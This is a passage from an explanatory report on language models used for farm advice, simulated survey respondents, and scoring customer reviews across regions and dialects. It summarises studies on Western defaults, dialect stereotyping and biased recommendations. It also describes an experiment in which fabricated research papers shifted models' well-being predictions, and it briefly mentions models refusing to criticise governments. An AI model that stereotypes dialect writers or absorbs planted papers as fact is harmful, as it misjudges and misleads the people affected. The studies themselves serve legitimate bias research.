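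All three trials will measure yields or productivity, along with income, revenue or profit. The Nigerian trial can't show whether having a chatbot is better than not having one, because every group gets one. The Ethiopian trial can, but its designers calculate that it can reliably detect only changes in farm revenue of about 21% or more. A 10% gain would matter a great deal to a poor household, but the trial could easily miss it.

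The trials are also too small to measure rare disasters. The Kenyan study plans to include 3,000 farmers, about half of whom will get the app. If bad advice destroyed the crops of one in every 1,000 farmers, the trial would include only one or two cases, which could be mistaken for losses from drought or pests. The trial could therefore show that the app raises average income without showing that its advice is safe. Developers would need to set up a way for farmers to report serious losses, and publish the reports.

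Research on older digital services gives some reason for optimism. The Devex opinion article *Customized digital advice can help farmers adapt and thrive* cites more than 15 randomised trials in eight countries and a meta-analysis that found higher yields overall. But a text-message service in India and training videos in Burkina Faso had limited effects. People generally wrote and checked the advice in such services before sending it, whereas a chatbot composes a new answer each time.

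### One extension worker for over a thousand farmers

Whether a chatbot does more harm than good depends partly on where farmers would otherwise get advice. Pethe puts the number of farmers per public extension worker at about 1,150 in India and 5,000 in Kenya. Collis and colleagues cite older figures of more than 750 and 1,000. Minkoff, Balasubramanian and colleagues give a range of 500 to 5,000 for public services, compared with a recommended 100. By any of these estimates, a worker has far too many farms to visit regularly.

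Government workers reach about 10% of Indian farm households, and large farms are much more likely to get a visit than small ones. Many other farmers rely on neighbours or on shops that sell seed and chemicals, and a shopkeeper earns more by recommending an expensive spray. For these farmers, a chatbot that is usually right could be an improvement even if it sometimes makes mistakes that a good agronomist would not.

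Chatbots do not reach all farmers. In many countries of Sub-Saharan Africa, fewer than 10% of farmers use any digital farming technology, according to the World Bank's *Can AI give small scale producers the right advice?*. Speech and translation software still works poorly for languages such as Gikuyu in Kenya and Bhojpuri in Bihar, so the farmers extension workers miss may also be the hardest for a chatbot to serve.

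The same mistake can do more damage where farmers can't easily check advice with an expert. Anhui has a telephone line, 12316, where agricultural specialists answer farmers' questions, and a call could have saved Wu's sesame. A farmer with no such service has more to gain from a chatbot but fewer chances to catch its errors. A chatbot's faulty answer about a common pest could also reach thousands of farms in the same week, whereas an extension worker's mistake affects only the farms that worker visits.

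Giving the chatbot to extension workers could reduce this risk, since they know local conditions and can reject bad advice. It might also let each worker help more people, though the shortage of workers would remain. The Ethiopian trial includes a group of villages where only the extension workers receive training on the app, so it can test whether farmers benefit from this approach.

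## Comparing simulated public opinion with real surveys

Surveys are slow and expensive, and many countries rarely run them. Some researchers and companies therefore survey a language model instead of people, a method called silicon sampling. They describe a person to the model, for example a woman in Brazil who is under 35 and works full-time, ask how she would answer, and repeat this with thousands of profiles. Comparing the model's answers with a real survey of the same population shows how accurate they are.

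A simulated survey can be right or wrong about a country's average, how countries rank, and the answers of individuals. In this invented example, four people in each of two countries rate their trust in the police from 0 to 10, and a model simulates the same eight people in the same order.

| Country | Real answers | Real average | Simulated answers | Simulated average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 4, 8, 10 | 6 | 7, 6, 6, 5 | 6 |
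| B | 1, 3, 5, 7 | 4 | 5, 4, 4, 3 | 4 |

The model gets the averages for both countries right and ranks country A above country B. But in each country it gives the highest score to the person with the least trust, and its scores for individuals are off by an average of 3 points. The averages match because these errors cancel out. The simulated answers are also much closer together than the real ones, which hides how divided each country is. If the model had added 2 points to every answer, it would still rank A above B, but both averages would be wrong.

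The early studies mostly compared averages and overall patterns of answers. The literature review in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (Wang, 2026) highlights two of them. Durmus and colleagues (2023) found that models' default answers were closer to some national populations than to others, and that naming a country shifted the answers but did not make them match that country's. Tao and colleagues (2024) compared five GPT models with surveys from 107 countries and territories. The default answers were closest to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries, and telling the model which culture to answer for reduced the error for most countries but did not remove it. *Performance and biases of Large Language Models in public opinion simulation* (Qu and Wang, 2024) found that ChatGPT simulated opinion better for Western, English-speaking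 and developed nations. Qi, Lyu and Luo (2024) also found an advantage for English-speaking countries, but their data came from the US, Germany and China, which differ in many ways besides language.

### Life satisfaction in 64 countries

In *Simulating human well-being with large language models*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) gave four models (Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini) descriptions of 1,000 people from each of 64 countries in the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and values. The descriptions included each person's income, health, religion, trust in the police and country. The models then predicted each person's life satisfaction from 0 to 10.

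The models' average errors in predicting life satisfaction ranged from 1.57 to 1.80 points. An ordinary regression trained on 80% of the respondents had an average error of 1.37 points on the rest. The regression had an advantage because the models were never given anyone's actual life satisfaction. The comparison is still useful to an agency that already has a survey and wonders whether a model could extend it.

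GPT-4o mini, Llama and Claude estimated life satisfaction least accurately in Ethiopia, and Gemma did worst in Mexico. GPT-4o mini and Llama were most accurate in the Netherlands. The models overestimated satisfaction in Ethiopia, Zimbabwe, Nigeria and Kenya, and tended to underestimate it in Latin America. After the researchers adjusted for people's circumstances, real satisfaction ranged from 2.1 points below the US level to 1.0 above it. The models' estimates mostly stayed within half a point of the US level, and Llama's within 0.2.

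The models overestimated how satisfied people in several African countries say they are, although in the earlier ratings models scored African residents low on intelligence and morality. The overestimate need not reflect a favourable bias towards Africa, because a model that predicts about the same satisfaction for similar people everywhere would make the same error.

Errors were generally larger in countries with lower incomes, less internet use and more inequality, and Pataranutaporn and colleagues attribute this partly to a lack of training text. However, their main measure is the part of the error that respondents' characteristics predict, averaged by country. The models' errors were largest for dissatisfied people, and poor countries have more people in hardship, so the measure may partly reflect who lives in a country rather than the models' knowledge of it. The differences that these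 characteristics could not explain were also related to national development for three of the models, but mostly not for Claude.

The income results are harder to explain this way. Life satisfaction rises more steeply with income in less developed countries than in richer ones, but all four models predicted almost the same slope for both groups. The models also gave too much weight to education and too little to people's sense of freedom.

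To look for a cause, the researchers ran a preregistered experiment, described most fully in a preprint by Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025), *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being—But Not Equally Everywhere*. They used an OpenAI model to write fake research papers about invented habits. In one set, people who listened to unicorn voices every day were more satisfied with life, and people with a dinosaur companion were less satisfied. The tested models read the papers and predicted life satisfaction for people with one of these habits or one of five habits in between, such as hearing messages from mythical beings. A control group read no papers, a placebo group read papers on unrelated inventions, and another group read papers with the findings reversed.

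GPT-4o mini, Gemma and Llama applied the findings beyond the two habits in the papers. Their predictions for the other five habits shifted gradually from one end of the series to the other, and when the findings were reversed, so was the shift. The placebo papers had no such effect. Claude's predictions moved only slightly.

The experiment shows that these models extend a finding to similarly worded cases. This may help explain why the models overrate education, since people often write about education as a route to a good life. But a person who believed the papers might also generalize in the same way from unicorns to other mythical beings. The experiment also didn't compare countries, so it can't explain why the models did worse on Ethiopia than on the Netherlands.

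### What the country's name contributes

The well-being study gave the models each respondent's country together with other information about them. Wang separated the country from the other information, using 42 European Social Survey questions on subjects such as trust, immigration, health and happiness. Wang's study covered 685 respondents in each of 30 countries and tested two small open-weight models, Qwen 2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B. For each question, Wang calculated the correlation between the simulated and real averages for the 30 countries. The table gives Qwen's median correlation across the 42 questions.

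| Information about each respondent | Median correlation |
|---|---|
| Age and gender | −0.03 |
| Age, gender and country | 0.52 |
| Country only | 0.52 |
| Full profile of 20 details, including country | 0.44 |

Naming the country produced nearly all the gain. Adding more personal details did not consistently improve the results, and adding education, work and income lowered the correlation. Income alone accounted for most of that drop, and it made the results worse even on questions about income.

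Pooling all the questions and countries gives a much higher correlation of 0.82, but this figure is misleading. Averages on a 0-to-10 question are usually higher than averages on a 1-to-4 question, so a model could score well just by staying within each scale, even if it gave every country the same answer.

The differences between countries could also come from the respondents, since national populations differ in age, education and religion. To test this, Wang changed every respondent's country to a wrong one and kept their other details the same, so a Finn might be labelled Bulgarian. If the other details produced the country differences, changing the label should have no effect.

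On the 29 questions without a reversed scale, the median correlation with the respondents' real countries was 0.56 when the model was given the right country name, 0.40 with no name and 0.34 with a wrong one. The model was therefore using the name. But the drop from no name to a wrong name was small, and its margin of error almost included zero.

The wrong name also didn't make the model simulate the named country. Wang found that the answers matched that country hardly any better than they matched the real one. The other details still gave clues to the real country, which a simple classifier could identify from them 28.7% of the time, compared with 3.3% by chance. The name seems to have the most influence when the model has little other information.

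Wang describes the effect as a "country-level assumption", a single expectation that the model attaches to a country's name. The experiments can't show whether the expectation comes from survey results in the training text or from stereotypes, because both could produce the same averages.

### Rankings reversed by an unlabelled scale

On 11 of the 42 questions, Qwen ranked the countries in roughly the reverse of their order in the real survey. The correlation was most negative, at −0.82, for the question of whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. Ten of the 11 questions had a scale that runs opposite to the wording. For example, in the real survey, 1 means strong agreement with the statement about gay men and lesbians and 5 means strong disagreement, but the prompt gave only the numbers 1 to 5. If the model treated 5 as strong agreement, it would give tolerant countries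 high scores, which the researcher would read as intolerance.

Wang tested this explanation on 22 questions by stating in words what each end of the scale meant. Adding the country's name had made the rankings worse on the reversed questions when the scale showed only numbers, but with the labels it improved the rankings on 8 of the 10 reversed questions in the main comparison. The labels had a similar effect in Llama. Without this test, a researcher could easily mistake a misread scale for prejudice about particular countries.

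The language of a prompt can also affect the answers, and Wang used only English. In *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses*, models prompted in English rather than Chinese rated the same case of depression as more severe and were more likely to recommend a therapist. Naming a culture also changed the answers, but the effect may depend on the model.

### Neighbouring countries and small samples

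Wang also estimated each country's results without a language model by averaging the survey results of other countries in its region. The typical error was 5.6% of the length of the scale, compared with 18.0% for Qwen with the full profile. On a scale from 0 to 10, these are errors of about 0.6 and 1.8 points. The regional average was more accurate on 41 of the 42 questions.

The two methods ranked countries about equally well. The neighbours' average had a median correlation of 0.55, and Qwen had 0.52 when given only the country's name. Two identical runs of the model typically differed by 0.06, so this gap is too small to matter.

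The neighbours' average works only where neighbours have been surveyed, as they have in most of Europe. In regions with few surveys, researchers would have little data to check a model against, even though a model might seem more useful there. Wang's results come entirely from a European survey, so they don't show that a model could estimate public opinion in those regions.

Asking a few real people may work better than simulating public opinion with a model. *Synthetic social data* (Ivetta, Moradbakhti and Calvo, 2025) compared synthetic data from six models with survey answers from the UK, the US, Argentina and China. The average of two randomly chosen respondents was closer to the true average than the synthetic data in 60.8% of cases. With 16 respondents, the figure was over 86%. These percentages combine the four countries, so they don't show whether the models did worse on Argentina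 or China.

### Predicting individuals

Wang's simulations barely predicted individuals' answers. Within a country, the typical correlation between a person's real and simulated answers was at most 0.03, while a regression using five demographic facts reached 0.21. Wang repeated the simulation and found that 95% of the variation among a country's simulated respondents was random. Qwen did no better when asked to predict a person's answer than when asked to answer as that person.

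A model could match a country's averages well and still predict individuals' answers poorly. Across the 42 questions, Qwen reproduced Switzerland's averages better than Israel's, but it predicted individual Israelis more accurately than individual Swiss, though still poorly. Slightly more than half of all country pairs changed order between the two measures.

The profiles did not name the political party a respondent supported, which may have made individuals harder to predict. More information about each person can help a great deal. Wang cites 2024 work by Park and colleagues, who gave models interviews or survey answers from the people being simulated. The models reproduced those people's answers 82% to 86% as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later.

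### Attempts at repair

One way to correct a model's predictions is to give it the information it is missing. Pataranutaporn and colleagues told Claude 3.5 Haiku that average life satisfaction is usually lower in sub-Saharan countries than in most other regions. Before this, Claude had predicted that life satisfaction in Ethiopia, Kenya, Nigeria and Zimbabwe was as high as in the US or higher, after adjustment for people's circumstances. Afterwards, its predictions for all four countries were lower, which reduced the error but did not remove it. Its predictions for Latin America and other regions also changed, although the added sentence did not mention them. The method requires someone to know the correct result already.

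In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) describe simulated people by their values instead of their demographics. They start with a real person's answers to survey questions on topics such as religion, authority and family. They turn each answer into a short description, give the model all the descriptions as a persona, and ask it different survey questions. They then average the model's answers over many personas to get an estimate for the country.

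The researchers tested newer models, such as GPT 5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemma 4, on ten places, including Ghana, Jordan, Moldova, Japan and the UK, and still found a Western default. When Gemma 4 31B answered as a typical person, its answers fell among those of Catholic European countries, and naming another country moved them only part of the way toward that country's answers. Value personas were more accurate than the other prompts for most combinations of model and country, with the largest gains in under-represented places such as Ghana.

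The simulated answers were still too similar to each other. A common solution is to raise the temperature, a setting that makes less likely answers more likely, but this also tends to pull the average towards the middle of the scale. Abels and colleagues therefore add a correction that restores the average:

$$q_k \propto p_k^{1/T}\, e^{\beta r_k}$$

Here $p_k$ is the original probability of answer $k$, $r_k$ is that answer's number on the scale, and $q_k$ is the new probability. A temperature $T$ above 1 spreads probability more evenly across the answers, and $\beta$ adjusts the probabilities to restore the original average answer. In this invented example, $T$ is 2 and the table gives the probability of each answer in percent.

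| Stage | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 4 | 20 | 65 | 10 | 3.79 |
| Higher temperature only | 5 | 11 | 24 | 43 | 17 | 3.56 |
| With the correction | 3 | 7 | 21 | 46 | 23 | 3.79 |

On questions not used to choose the temperature, the corrected spread was much closer to that of real respondents. The correction can't fix a wrong average because it is designed to keep the average unchanged.

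The personas need real survey answers from the country concerned, so researchers can use them to add questions to an existing survey but not to make up for the lack of one. Abels and colleagues compared the personas with other prompts, not with a regression or an average of neighbouring countries, so it is unclear whether a language model is the best way to use those survey answers. They also don't claim to predict individuals' answers.

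In their results, model size had no clear effect when the prompt gave only a country, but larger models tended to make better use of demographic details and values. A larger model might therefore gain more from the personal details that did not help Qwen in Wang's study. The well-being study also used mostly small or inexpensive models, so the strongest models of 2026 may not make errors of the same size.

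### Opinions and responses to an intervention

Governments and charities often want to know what would change people's minds, such as which message would increase support for a climate policy. The effect of a message is the difference in support between people who saw it and people who did not. A simulation can estimate support in both groups fairly well and still get that difference wrong.

Suppose average support in a real survey is 60 points without a message and 62 with it. One simulation gives 61 and 67, and another gives 50 and 52. The first is closer to the real answers in both groups but triples the effect from 2 points to 6. The second is 10 points too low in both groups but gets the effect right.

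Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, found that this is a practical problem. They used three lightweight models, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, to simulate 59,508 people from 62 countries who had taken part in an experiment. Participants had seen one of 11 climate interventions or none, then reported their beliefs and support for policies, and could take part in a task that led to tree planting.

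On a 100-point scale, the models' predictions of individual answers were off by 24.3 to 26.1 points, slightly more than those of two regressions fitted to real answers (23.0 and 23.7). But their predictions of the interventions' effects were off by 8.7 to 9.4 points, about twice as much as the regressions'. Across countries, accuracy in predicting answers was almost unrelated to accuracy in predicting effects (rank correlation 0.10). For GPT-4o mini, only Chile, China and Portugal ranked in the top ten for accuracy on both measures.

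Making the answers more realistic could make the estimated effects less accurate. When Li and Ji gave the models real answers from similar people in the same country, errors in individual answers fell overall, but errors in the estimated effects rose in 8 of the 9 combinations of model and outcome. For Claude, the error on tree planting rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. A research team without experimental data would have chosen this prompt because its answers looked better.

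One reason may be that simulated people act on their beliefs more consistently than real people do. The correlation between belief in climate change and tree planting was 0.11 among real participants but 0.39 in GPT-4o mini's simulation. Telling the model to weaken this link did not reliably help. Li and Ji found the same mismatch between how realistic the answers were and how accurate the effects were in two further experiments, covering 12 and 27 countries. All three experiments were about climate change, so results may differ for other subjects.

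### Is a less Western answer always better?

Most of these studies treat a closer match with local opinion as an improvement. Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025) ask in *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* whether a closer match can conflict with human rights. WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic.

Researchers put World Values Survey questions to five older models without naming a country. They measured how far each model's answers leaned towards those of Western countries, on a scale where 0 means no lean. They then used a majority vote of three models to decide whether each answer violated the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

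| Model | Tilt towards Western countries | Answers judged to violate rights (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.28 | 13.9 |
| GPT-4 | 0.25 | 11.9 |
| Llama-3 | 0.23 | 14.7 |
| Qwen | 0.14 | 14.0 |
| BLOOM | 0.11 | 15.6 |

Zhou and colleagues' results for five models are too mixed to establish a general trade-off between reducing Western bias and respecting human rights. They conclude that the less Western models, BLOOM and Qwen, were 2% to 4% more likely to give answers that violated human rights. This is true in comparison with GPT-4, but GPT-3.5, which leaned furthest towards Western countries, did almost exactly as badly as Qwen, and Llama-3 did worse than Qwen despite being more Western.

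The measure has problems too. Some of the answers were clearly discriminatory, such as agreeing that a man who can't father children is not a real man. But the judges also counted a model's answer that officials "fairly often" prevent opposition candidates from running as a violation, even though this is a statement about how elections work and could be true.

When people checked 150 of the verdicts, the judges were right 91% of the time. But only about 14% of all answers counted as violations, so if the checked sample was similar, a judge that never found a violation would have been right about 86% of the time.

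The conflict is easier to resolve when a model is simulating a survey than when it is giving advice. In the real survey, 91% of New Zealanders but only 23% of people in Tajikistan said it is never justified for a man to beat his wife. A simulation of Tajikistan that gave the New Zealand figure would be wrong, and it could hide a serious problem from an organisation trying to protect women there. But a chatbot that told a user in Tajikistan that such violence is sometimes acceptable would be endorsing that opinion. Developers can aim to describe local opinion accurately without training a model to endorse it.

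### Real uses and possible harms

Simulated respondents are already in use, mostly in market research and American polling. In March 2026 the news site Axios reported that a majority of people trust their own doctors and nurses. According to Silver Bulletin's *AI polls are fake polls*, those "people" were language models run by the company Aaru, which Axios did not mention. The Public Sentiment Institute added 114 AI agents to 373 real respondents, so nearly a quarter of the combined sample was artificial. Aaru's publicised clients are mainly businesses, such as McDonald's, which have more use for simulated customers than for simulated voters.

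Polling organisations disagree about simulating public opinion, which New Statesman (2026) calls perhaps the most controversial use of AI in modern polling. The US poll aggregator FiftyPlusOne leaves synthetic polls out of its averages and gives its reasons in *Why 50+1 isn't collecting "synthetic polls"*. The survey firm Verian argues that simulated answers can't replace real ones, especially where research informs public policy.

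Gallup is testing simulated people built from in-depth interviews with about 1,000 members of its US panel. In *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses*, Marlar and Ritter say that Gallup will not use these simulations for its published population estimates, but that they might be useful for modelling groups that are hard to reach. Polling companies also have the fewest real answers from these groups to check the simulations against.

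None of these examples involves a government or aid agency setting policy in a poorer country. Pataranutaporn and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that nobody was yet using language models to predict well-being worldwide. The harms below are therefore risks, not documented cases.

An agency that used simulated life satisfaction to decide where to send help could send too little to Ethiopia or Zimbabwe, because the models overestimate satisfaction there. The models also underestimate how much income matters in less developed countries, so they could make cash payments to poor households look less worthwhile than they are. Both would be allocative harms. Political questions carry a further risk when a model refuses to criticise a government.

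National averages can also hide errors about groups within a country. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026), a study of Singapore, cites earlier work in which simulations were more accurate for "young, male, Chinese, and Christian" personas. A ministry that relied on such a simulation could misjudge what older residents, women and religious or ethnic minorities want.

Surveys are especially valuable after a sudden change such as a coup, a drought or a jump in food prices. Nate Silver, editor of Silver Bulletin, points out that a pollster won't detect a shift in a group's opinion without reaching the group directly. A model trained before the event would keep simulating the old opinions, and a country with few surveys would have little evidence to correct the simulation.

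## Customer reviews and regional ways of writing

Companies can also analyse real customer feedback, such as reviews, emails, chat messages and recorded calls. A language model can give each one a score, a topic or a level of urgency. Researchers call the scoring sentiment analysis. The company can then average the scores by hotel, shop or region, and pass the worst cases to staff.

A model can score reviews from one region less accurately even if no review names a place. In British English "quite good" often means only fairly good, while in American English it usually means very good. In mainland China *zhìliàng* is the everyday word for quality, but in Taiwan it usually means mass. A model trained mostly on the more common variety of a language may misread reviews written in another variety.

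### Hotel reviews from Taiwan and mainland China

For *Using Contextually Aligned Online Reviews to Measure LLMs' Performance Disparities* (2025), Tang, Huang and colleagues collected about 1.4 million Booking.com reviews by Mandarin writers from Taiwan and mainland China. The reviews date from August 2021 to August 2024 and cover hotels in six Asian countries and regions. Writers from Taiwan wrote nearly 96% of them.

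The researchers paired each mainland review they could with a Taiwanese review of the same hotel that was similar in length and in the same broad rating class (1–3, 4–7 or 8–10), which gave them 22,918 pairs. Six models from 2024 then read each review without its rating and guessed the rating from 1 to 10.

The table shows how often, in percent, each model guessed the exact rating when the review was a single block of text. The gaps are mainland accuracy minus Taiwanese accuracy, in percentage points. Short reviews have fewer than 50 characters.

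| Model | Taiwan | Mainland | Gap, all reviews | Gap, short | Gap, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.2 | 25.0 | 2.8 | 1.6 | 5.0 |
| Llama 3 405B | 30.4 | 32.8 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3 70B | 30.5 | 32.3 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 19.3 | 19.8 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 1.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 17.4 | 18.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.8 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 14.5 | 15.0 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1.5 |

All six gaps were statistically significant for long reviews, but only the first three models in the table had a significant gap for short ones. The gaps are small compared with the differences between models. Switching from GPT-4o to Llama 3 70B would raise accuracy on Taiwanese reviews by about eight points, three times as much as closing GPT-4o's regional gap would.

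A guess one point off counts as equally wrong under exact accuracy as a guess six points off, so Tang and colleagues also measured mean squared error, which penalises large misses more. By this measure, GPT-4o's gap was larger for short reviews (4.09 for Taiwan and 3.39 for the mainland) than for long ones (1.83 and 1.57), whereas its accuracy gap was larger for long reviews.

Booking.com asks reviewers for a title, positive points and negative points separately. When the prompt kept these labels, the accuracy gap shrank for every model except Llama 3 405B, and it disappeared for the three smallest models. A company that designs its own feedback form could therefore reduce the problem simply by providing separate boxes for praise and complaints.

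Tang and colleagues ran 54 comparisons, one for each combination of model, format and length group. Accuracy differed significantly in 38 of them, and in 36 of those it was lower for Taiwan. These counts overstate the evidence somewhat, because a third of the comparisons combine short and long reviews that are tested separately in the rest.

### Are the Taiwanese reviews harder to score?

Pairing reviews by hotel rules out the possibility that one group stayed in better or more easily described hotels. Matching them by length matters because short reviews contain fewer clues. The two groups' average ratings were also almost identical, so a model that tends to predict high ratings would not automatically do better on one of them.

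The pairing does not control for what people chose to write. Two guests may both give a hotel an 8, but one may complain about the noise while the other praises the breakfast. To check for such differences, Tang and colleagues asked ten native speakers, five from mainland China and five from Taiwan, to guess the ratings of 100 reviews, which were converted to the script each reader was used to. After the researchers excluded two Taiwanese participants with very low accuracy, the remaining readers correctly guessed 37% of the mainland ratings and 29% of the Taiwanese ones.

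This eight-point gap is larger than any model's. It suggests that the Taiwanese reviews may give weaker clues to their ratings, in which case the models would do worse on them even with a perfect grasp of Taiwan Mandarin. But the test is small, and when native speakers judged how well each rating matched its review, they gave the Taiwanese reviews higher marks (4.0 out of 5, against 3.6 for the mainland ones). Different people judged each group, so the mainland judges may just have been stricter.

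A translation test comes closer to isolating the effect of the language variety because it keeps the content of each review the same. When Tang and colleagues used Google Translate to turn the Taiwanese reviews into Mainland Mandarin, GPT-4o's accuracy rose by 0.6 to 0.8 points, which is between a quarter and two-fifths of its accuracy gap, depending on the format. This may still overstate the effect of the variety, since the squared error fell after translation in both directions, and translation may also tidy up the text.

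The models clearly did worse on reviews by Taiwanese guests, but the study does not establish how much of the difference comes from Taiwan Mandarin itself. The cause may not matter much to a company that relies on the scores, because the models score reviews by customers in Taiwan less accurately either way.

### What the errors do to a satisfaction score

Less accurate scores do not necessarily mean lower scores. In this invented example, two models score the same four reviews.

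| | Review 1 | Review 2 | Review 3 | Review 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guests' own ratings | 9 | 9 | 8 | 6 | 8.0 |
| Model with scattered errors | 10 | 8 | 9 | 5 | 8.0 |
| Model that always scores too low | 8 | 8 | 7 | 5 | 7.0 |

Both models get every rating wrong by one point, so they have the same accuracy (zero) and squared error (1), but only one changes the hotel's average. Tang and colleagues report accuracy and squared error but not the direction of the errors, so their results are compatible with either pattern.

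The published figures do allow an estimate of the possible effect, because mean squared error breaks down into two parts:

$$\text{MSE} = (\text{average error})^2 + \text{variance of the errors}$$

For single blocks of text, GPT-4o's MSE was 3.32 for Taiwanese reviews and 2.77 for mainland ones. If the errors cancel out on average, a typical error on a Taiwanese review would be about 1.8 points, and the average of 400 independent reviews would usually be within 0.2 points of the truth. The regional gap would then hardly affect the hotel's score.

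Suppose errors on mainland reviews still cancel out, but the extra 0.55 in the Taiwanese figure comes entirely from a constant shift. The shift would be the square root of 0.55, or about 0.74 points. A hotel whose Taiwanese guests gave it an average of 8.4 would appear to have 7.7 or 9.1, depending on the direction of the shift. If half of its guests were Taiwanese, its overall score would move by about 0.37 points, which could change its position among similar hotels. Collecting more reviews would not correct this, because a constant shift does not average out.

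Scattered errors can still hurt individual customers. If a hotel chain calls back every guest whose message scores 3 or lower, a furious guest whose message scores 5 gets no call, even if the chain's average is exactly right. On Booking.com, the guest's rating would reveal the mistake. Emails and chat messages usually have no rating to check against, so a company would need staff from each region to score a sample by hand and compare the average error as well as the accuracy.

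### Stereotypes about dialect writers

The way someone writes can also change what a model infers about them. Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, controlled the content more tightly than the hotel study could. They took 350 Wikipedia articles written in seven regional varieties, including Bavarian, Alemannic and Low German, and translated each into standard German, with a native speaker correcting the translations. They then had ten models, from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 to GPT-5 Mini, compare the writers of the two versions.

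In one task, the models assigned adjectives such as "scholarly" or "illiterate" to either the dialect writer or the standard writer. The adjectives described six traits that Germans associate with dialect speakers in surveys (careless, closed-minded, friendly, rural, temperamental and uneducated) or their opposites. The bias score is the share of the dialect writer's adjectives that fit the stereotype, plus the share of the standard writer's adjectives that fit the opposite, minus 1. If four of the five adjectives given to the dialect writer mean "uneducated", and four of the five given to the standard writer mean "educated", the score is 0.8 + 0.8 − 1, or 0.6. Random assignment would give a score of about zero.

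GPT-5 Mini scored the maximum of 1.0 on education, meaning it always treated the dialect writer as the uneducated one. Qwen 2.5 72B scored 0.99 on carelessness. Friendliness is the only positive stereotype of the six, and the models reversed it most often, describing the dialect writer as unfriendly.

In the other task, the models wrote short profiles of both writers and then decided, for example, which one should visit a job stall for psychiatrists and which a stall for farmworkers. GPT-5 Mini scored 0.91 on the education decisions, so it followed the stereotype about 95% of the time. Larger models were usually more biased than smaller ones from the same family. Johannes Gutenberg University Mainz's *AI language models show bias against regional German dialects* (2025) also reports that the models linked dialect writers to anger-management workshops and homes in the countryside.

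Bui and colleagues tested whether models simply treat dialect as bad spelling by corrupting about half the words in the standard German texts with typos and misplaced words. Except on friendliness, every model was more biased against the dialect texts than against the corrupted ones, and the difference was statistically significant for most models and traits. The models also showed bias when the prompt contained no dialect and only stated that a person writes in one. When the models made decisions, this label usually had a stronger effect than the dialect text.

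The results for rural homes are weaker evidence of bias than those for education, because dialect speakers are in fact more likely to live outside cities. The job stalls are also weaker evidence than a hiring test would be, since the model had no information about either person's qualifications and had to assign each to a different stall. Few customers write to a company in the full dialect of a Bavarian Wikipedia article. A complaint with a few regional words might have a much smaller effect, which researchers could test by adding dialect features to ordinary messages one at a time.

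A dialect can signal both region and social class, and comparing it with the standard language doesn't separate the two. Abdullah and Orji, computer scientists at Dalhousie University in Canada, designed an experiment that can separate them, according to Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026). They wrote 260 sets of sentences, each expressing the same meaning in Standard American English, African American Vernacular English, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. Ten open-weight models judged the writers as possible tenants, neighbours and roommates, and associated the varieties with different stereotypes. Comparing the American and Nigerian standard varieties shows the effect of country, while comparing Nigerian Standard English with Pidgin shows the effect of prestige within one country.

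### Restaurants for Indian English speakers

Dialect can influence what a model recommends to customers as well as how it judges them. In *An Investigation of Linguistic Biases in LLM-Based Recommendations*, Venkateswaran, Ang and colleagues (2026) changed only how the customer asked, whereas the experiment on gifts and brands named the friends' countries. The researchers used Southern American English, Indian English and a mixture of Hindi and English to write 30 questions about where to eat. Each prompt listed 100 American and 100 Indian restaurants from the review site Yelp, and the model had to recommend 20 from their names alone.

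The table shows how many more Indian restaurants each model recommended, on average, than it did for the Southern American version. A dash means the researchers report no significant increase.

| Model | Indian English | Mixed Hindi and English |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | +3.8 | +5.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +2.1 | +2.5 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | +3.1 | – |
| Mistral 7B | – | – |
| gpt-oss-120b | – | – |
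| gpt-oss-20b | – | – |

Llama 3.1 70B changed almost a third of its recommendations when the customer mixed Hindi into the prompt. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b shifted in the opposite direction, recommending fewer Indian restaurants for the mixed prompts. The effect depends on the model, but model size doesn't predict it.

The study had three regional versions of the questions but no neutral one, so it can't show whether Llama steered Indian English speakers towards Indian food, Southerners towards American food, or both. Some versions also differed in more than dialect. In the paper's example, "I'm hungry" became "I'm dying of hunger" in the mixed version, which also asked for "tasty food".

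Some customers who write in Hindi and English would welcome more Indian restaurants, but they didn't ask for a cuisine, and a visitor from Delhi who wants to try barbecue would see fewer places that serve it. Restaurants could also lose business if customers in their area mostly write in a way that leads the model to recommend other places.

Venkateswaran and colleagues repeated the test with Walmart products in seven categories. Several differences were significant, but they followed no consistent pattern. Llama 3.1 70B recommended more sports, home, clothing and exercise products to customers who mixed Hindi and English, while Mistral 7B recommended more health and home products. Unlike the restaurant results, these differences don't match an obvious stereotype, so they may reflect how particular phrases interact with product names.

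### Customers who speak instead of writing

When customers phone a company, speech software often turns the call into text before a model scores it, so transcription mistakes affect the score. *Mind the Accent Gap* (2026) tested speech recognition for financial voice assistants on British and other accents. One version of Alibaba's Qwen3 system got 22.2% of words wrong for Scottish speakers, and its error rates for the best and worst accent groups were 9.4 percentage points apart. Another system, Nemotron, had a gap of 2.3 points, and further training reduced it to 1.5 while lowering the overall error rate.

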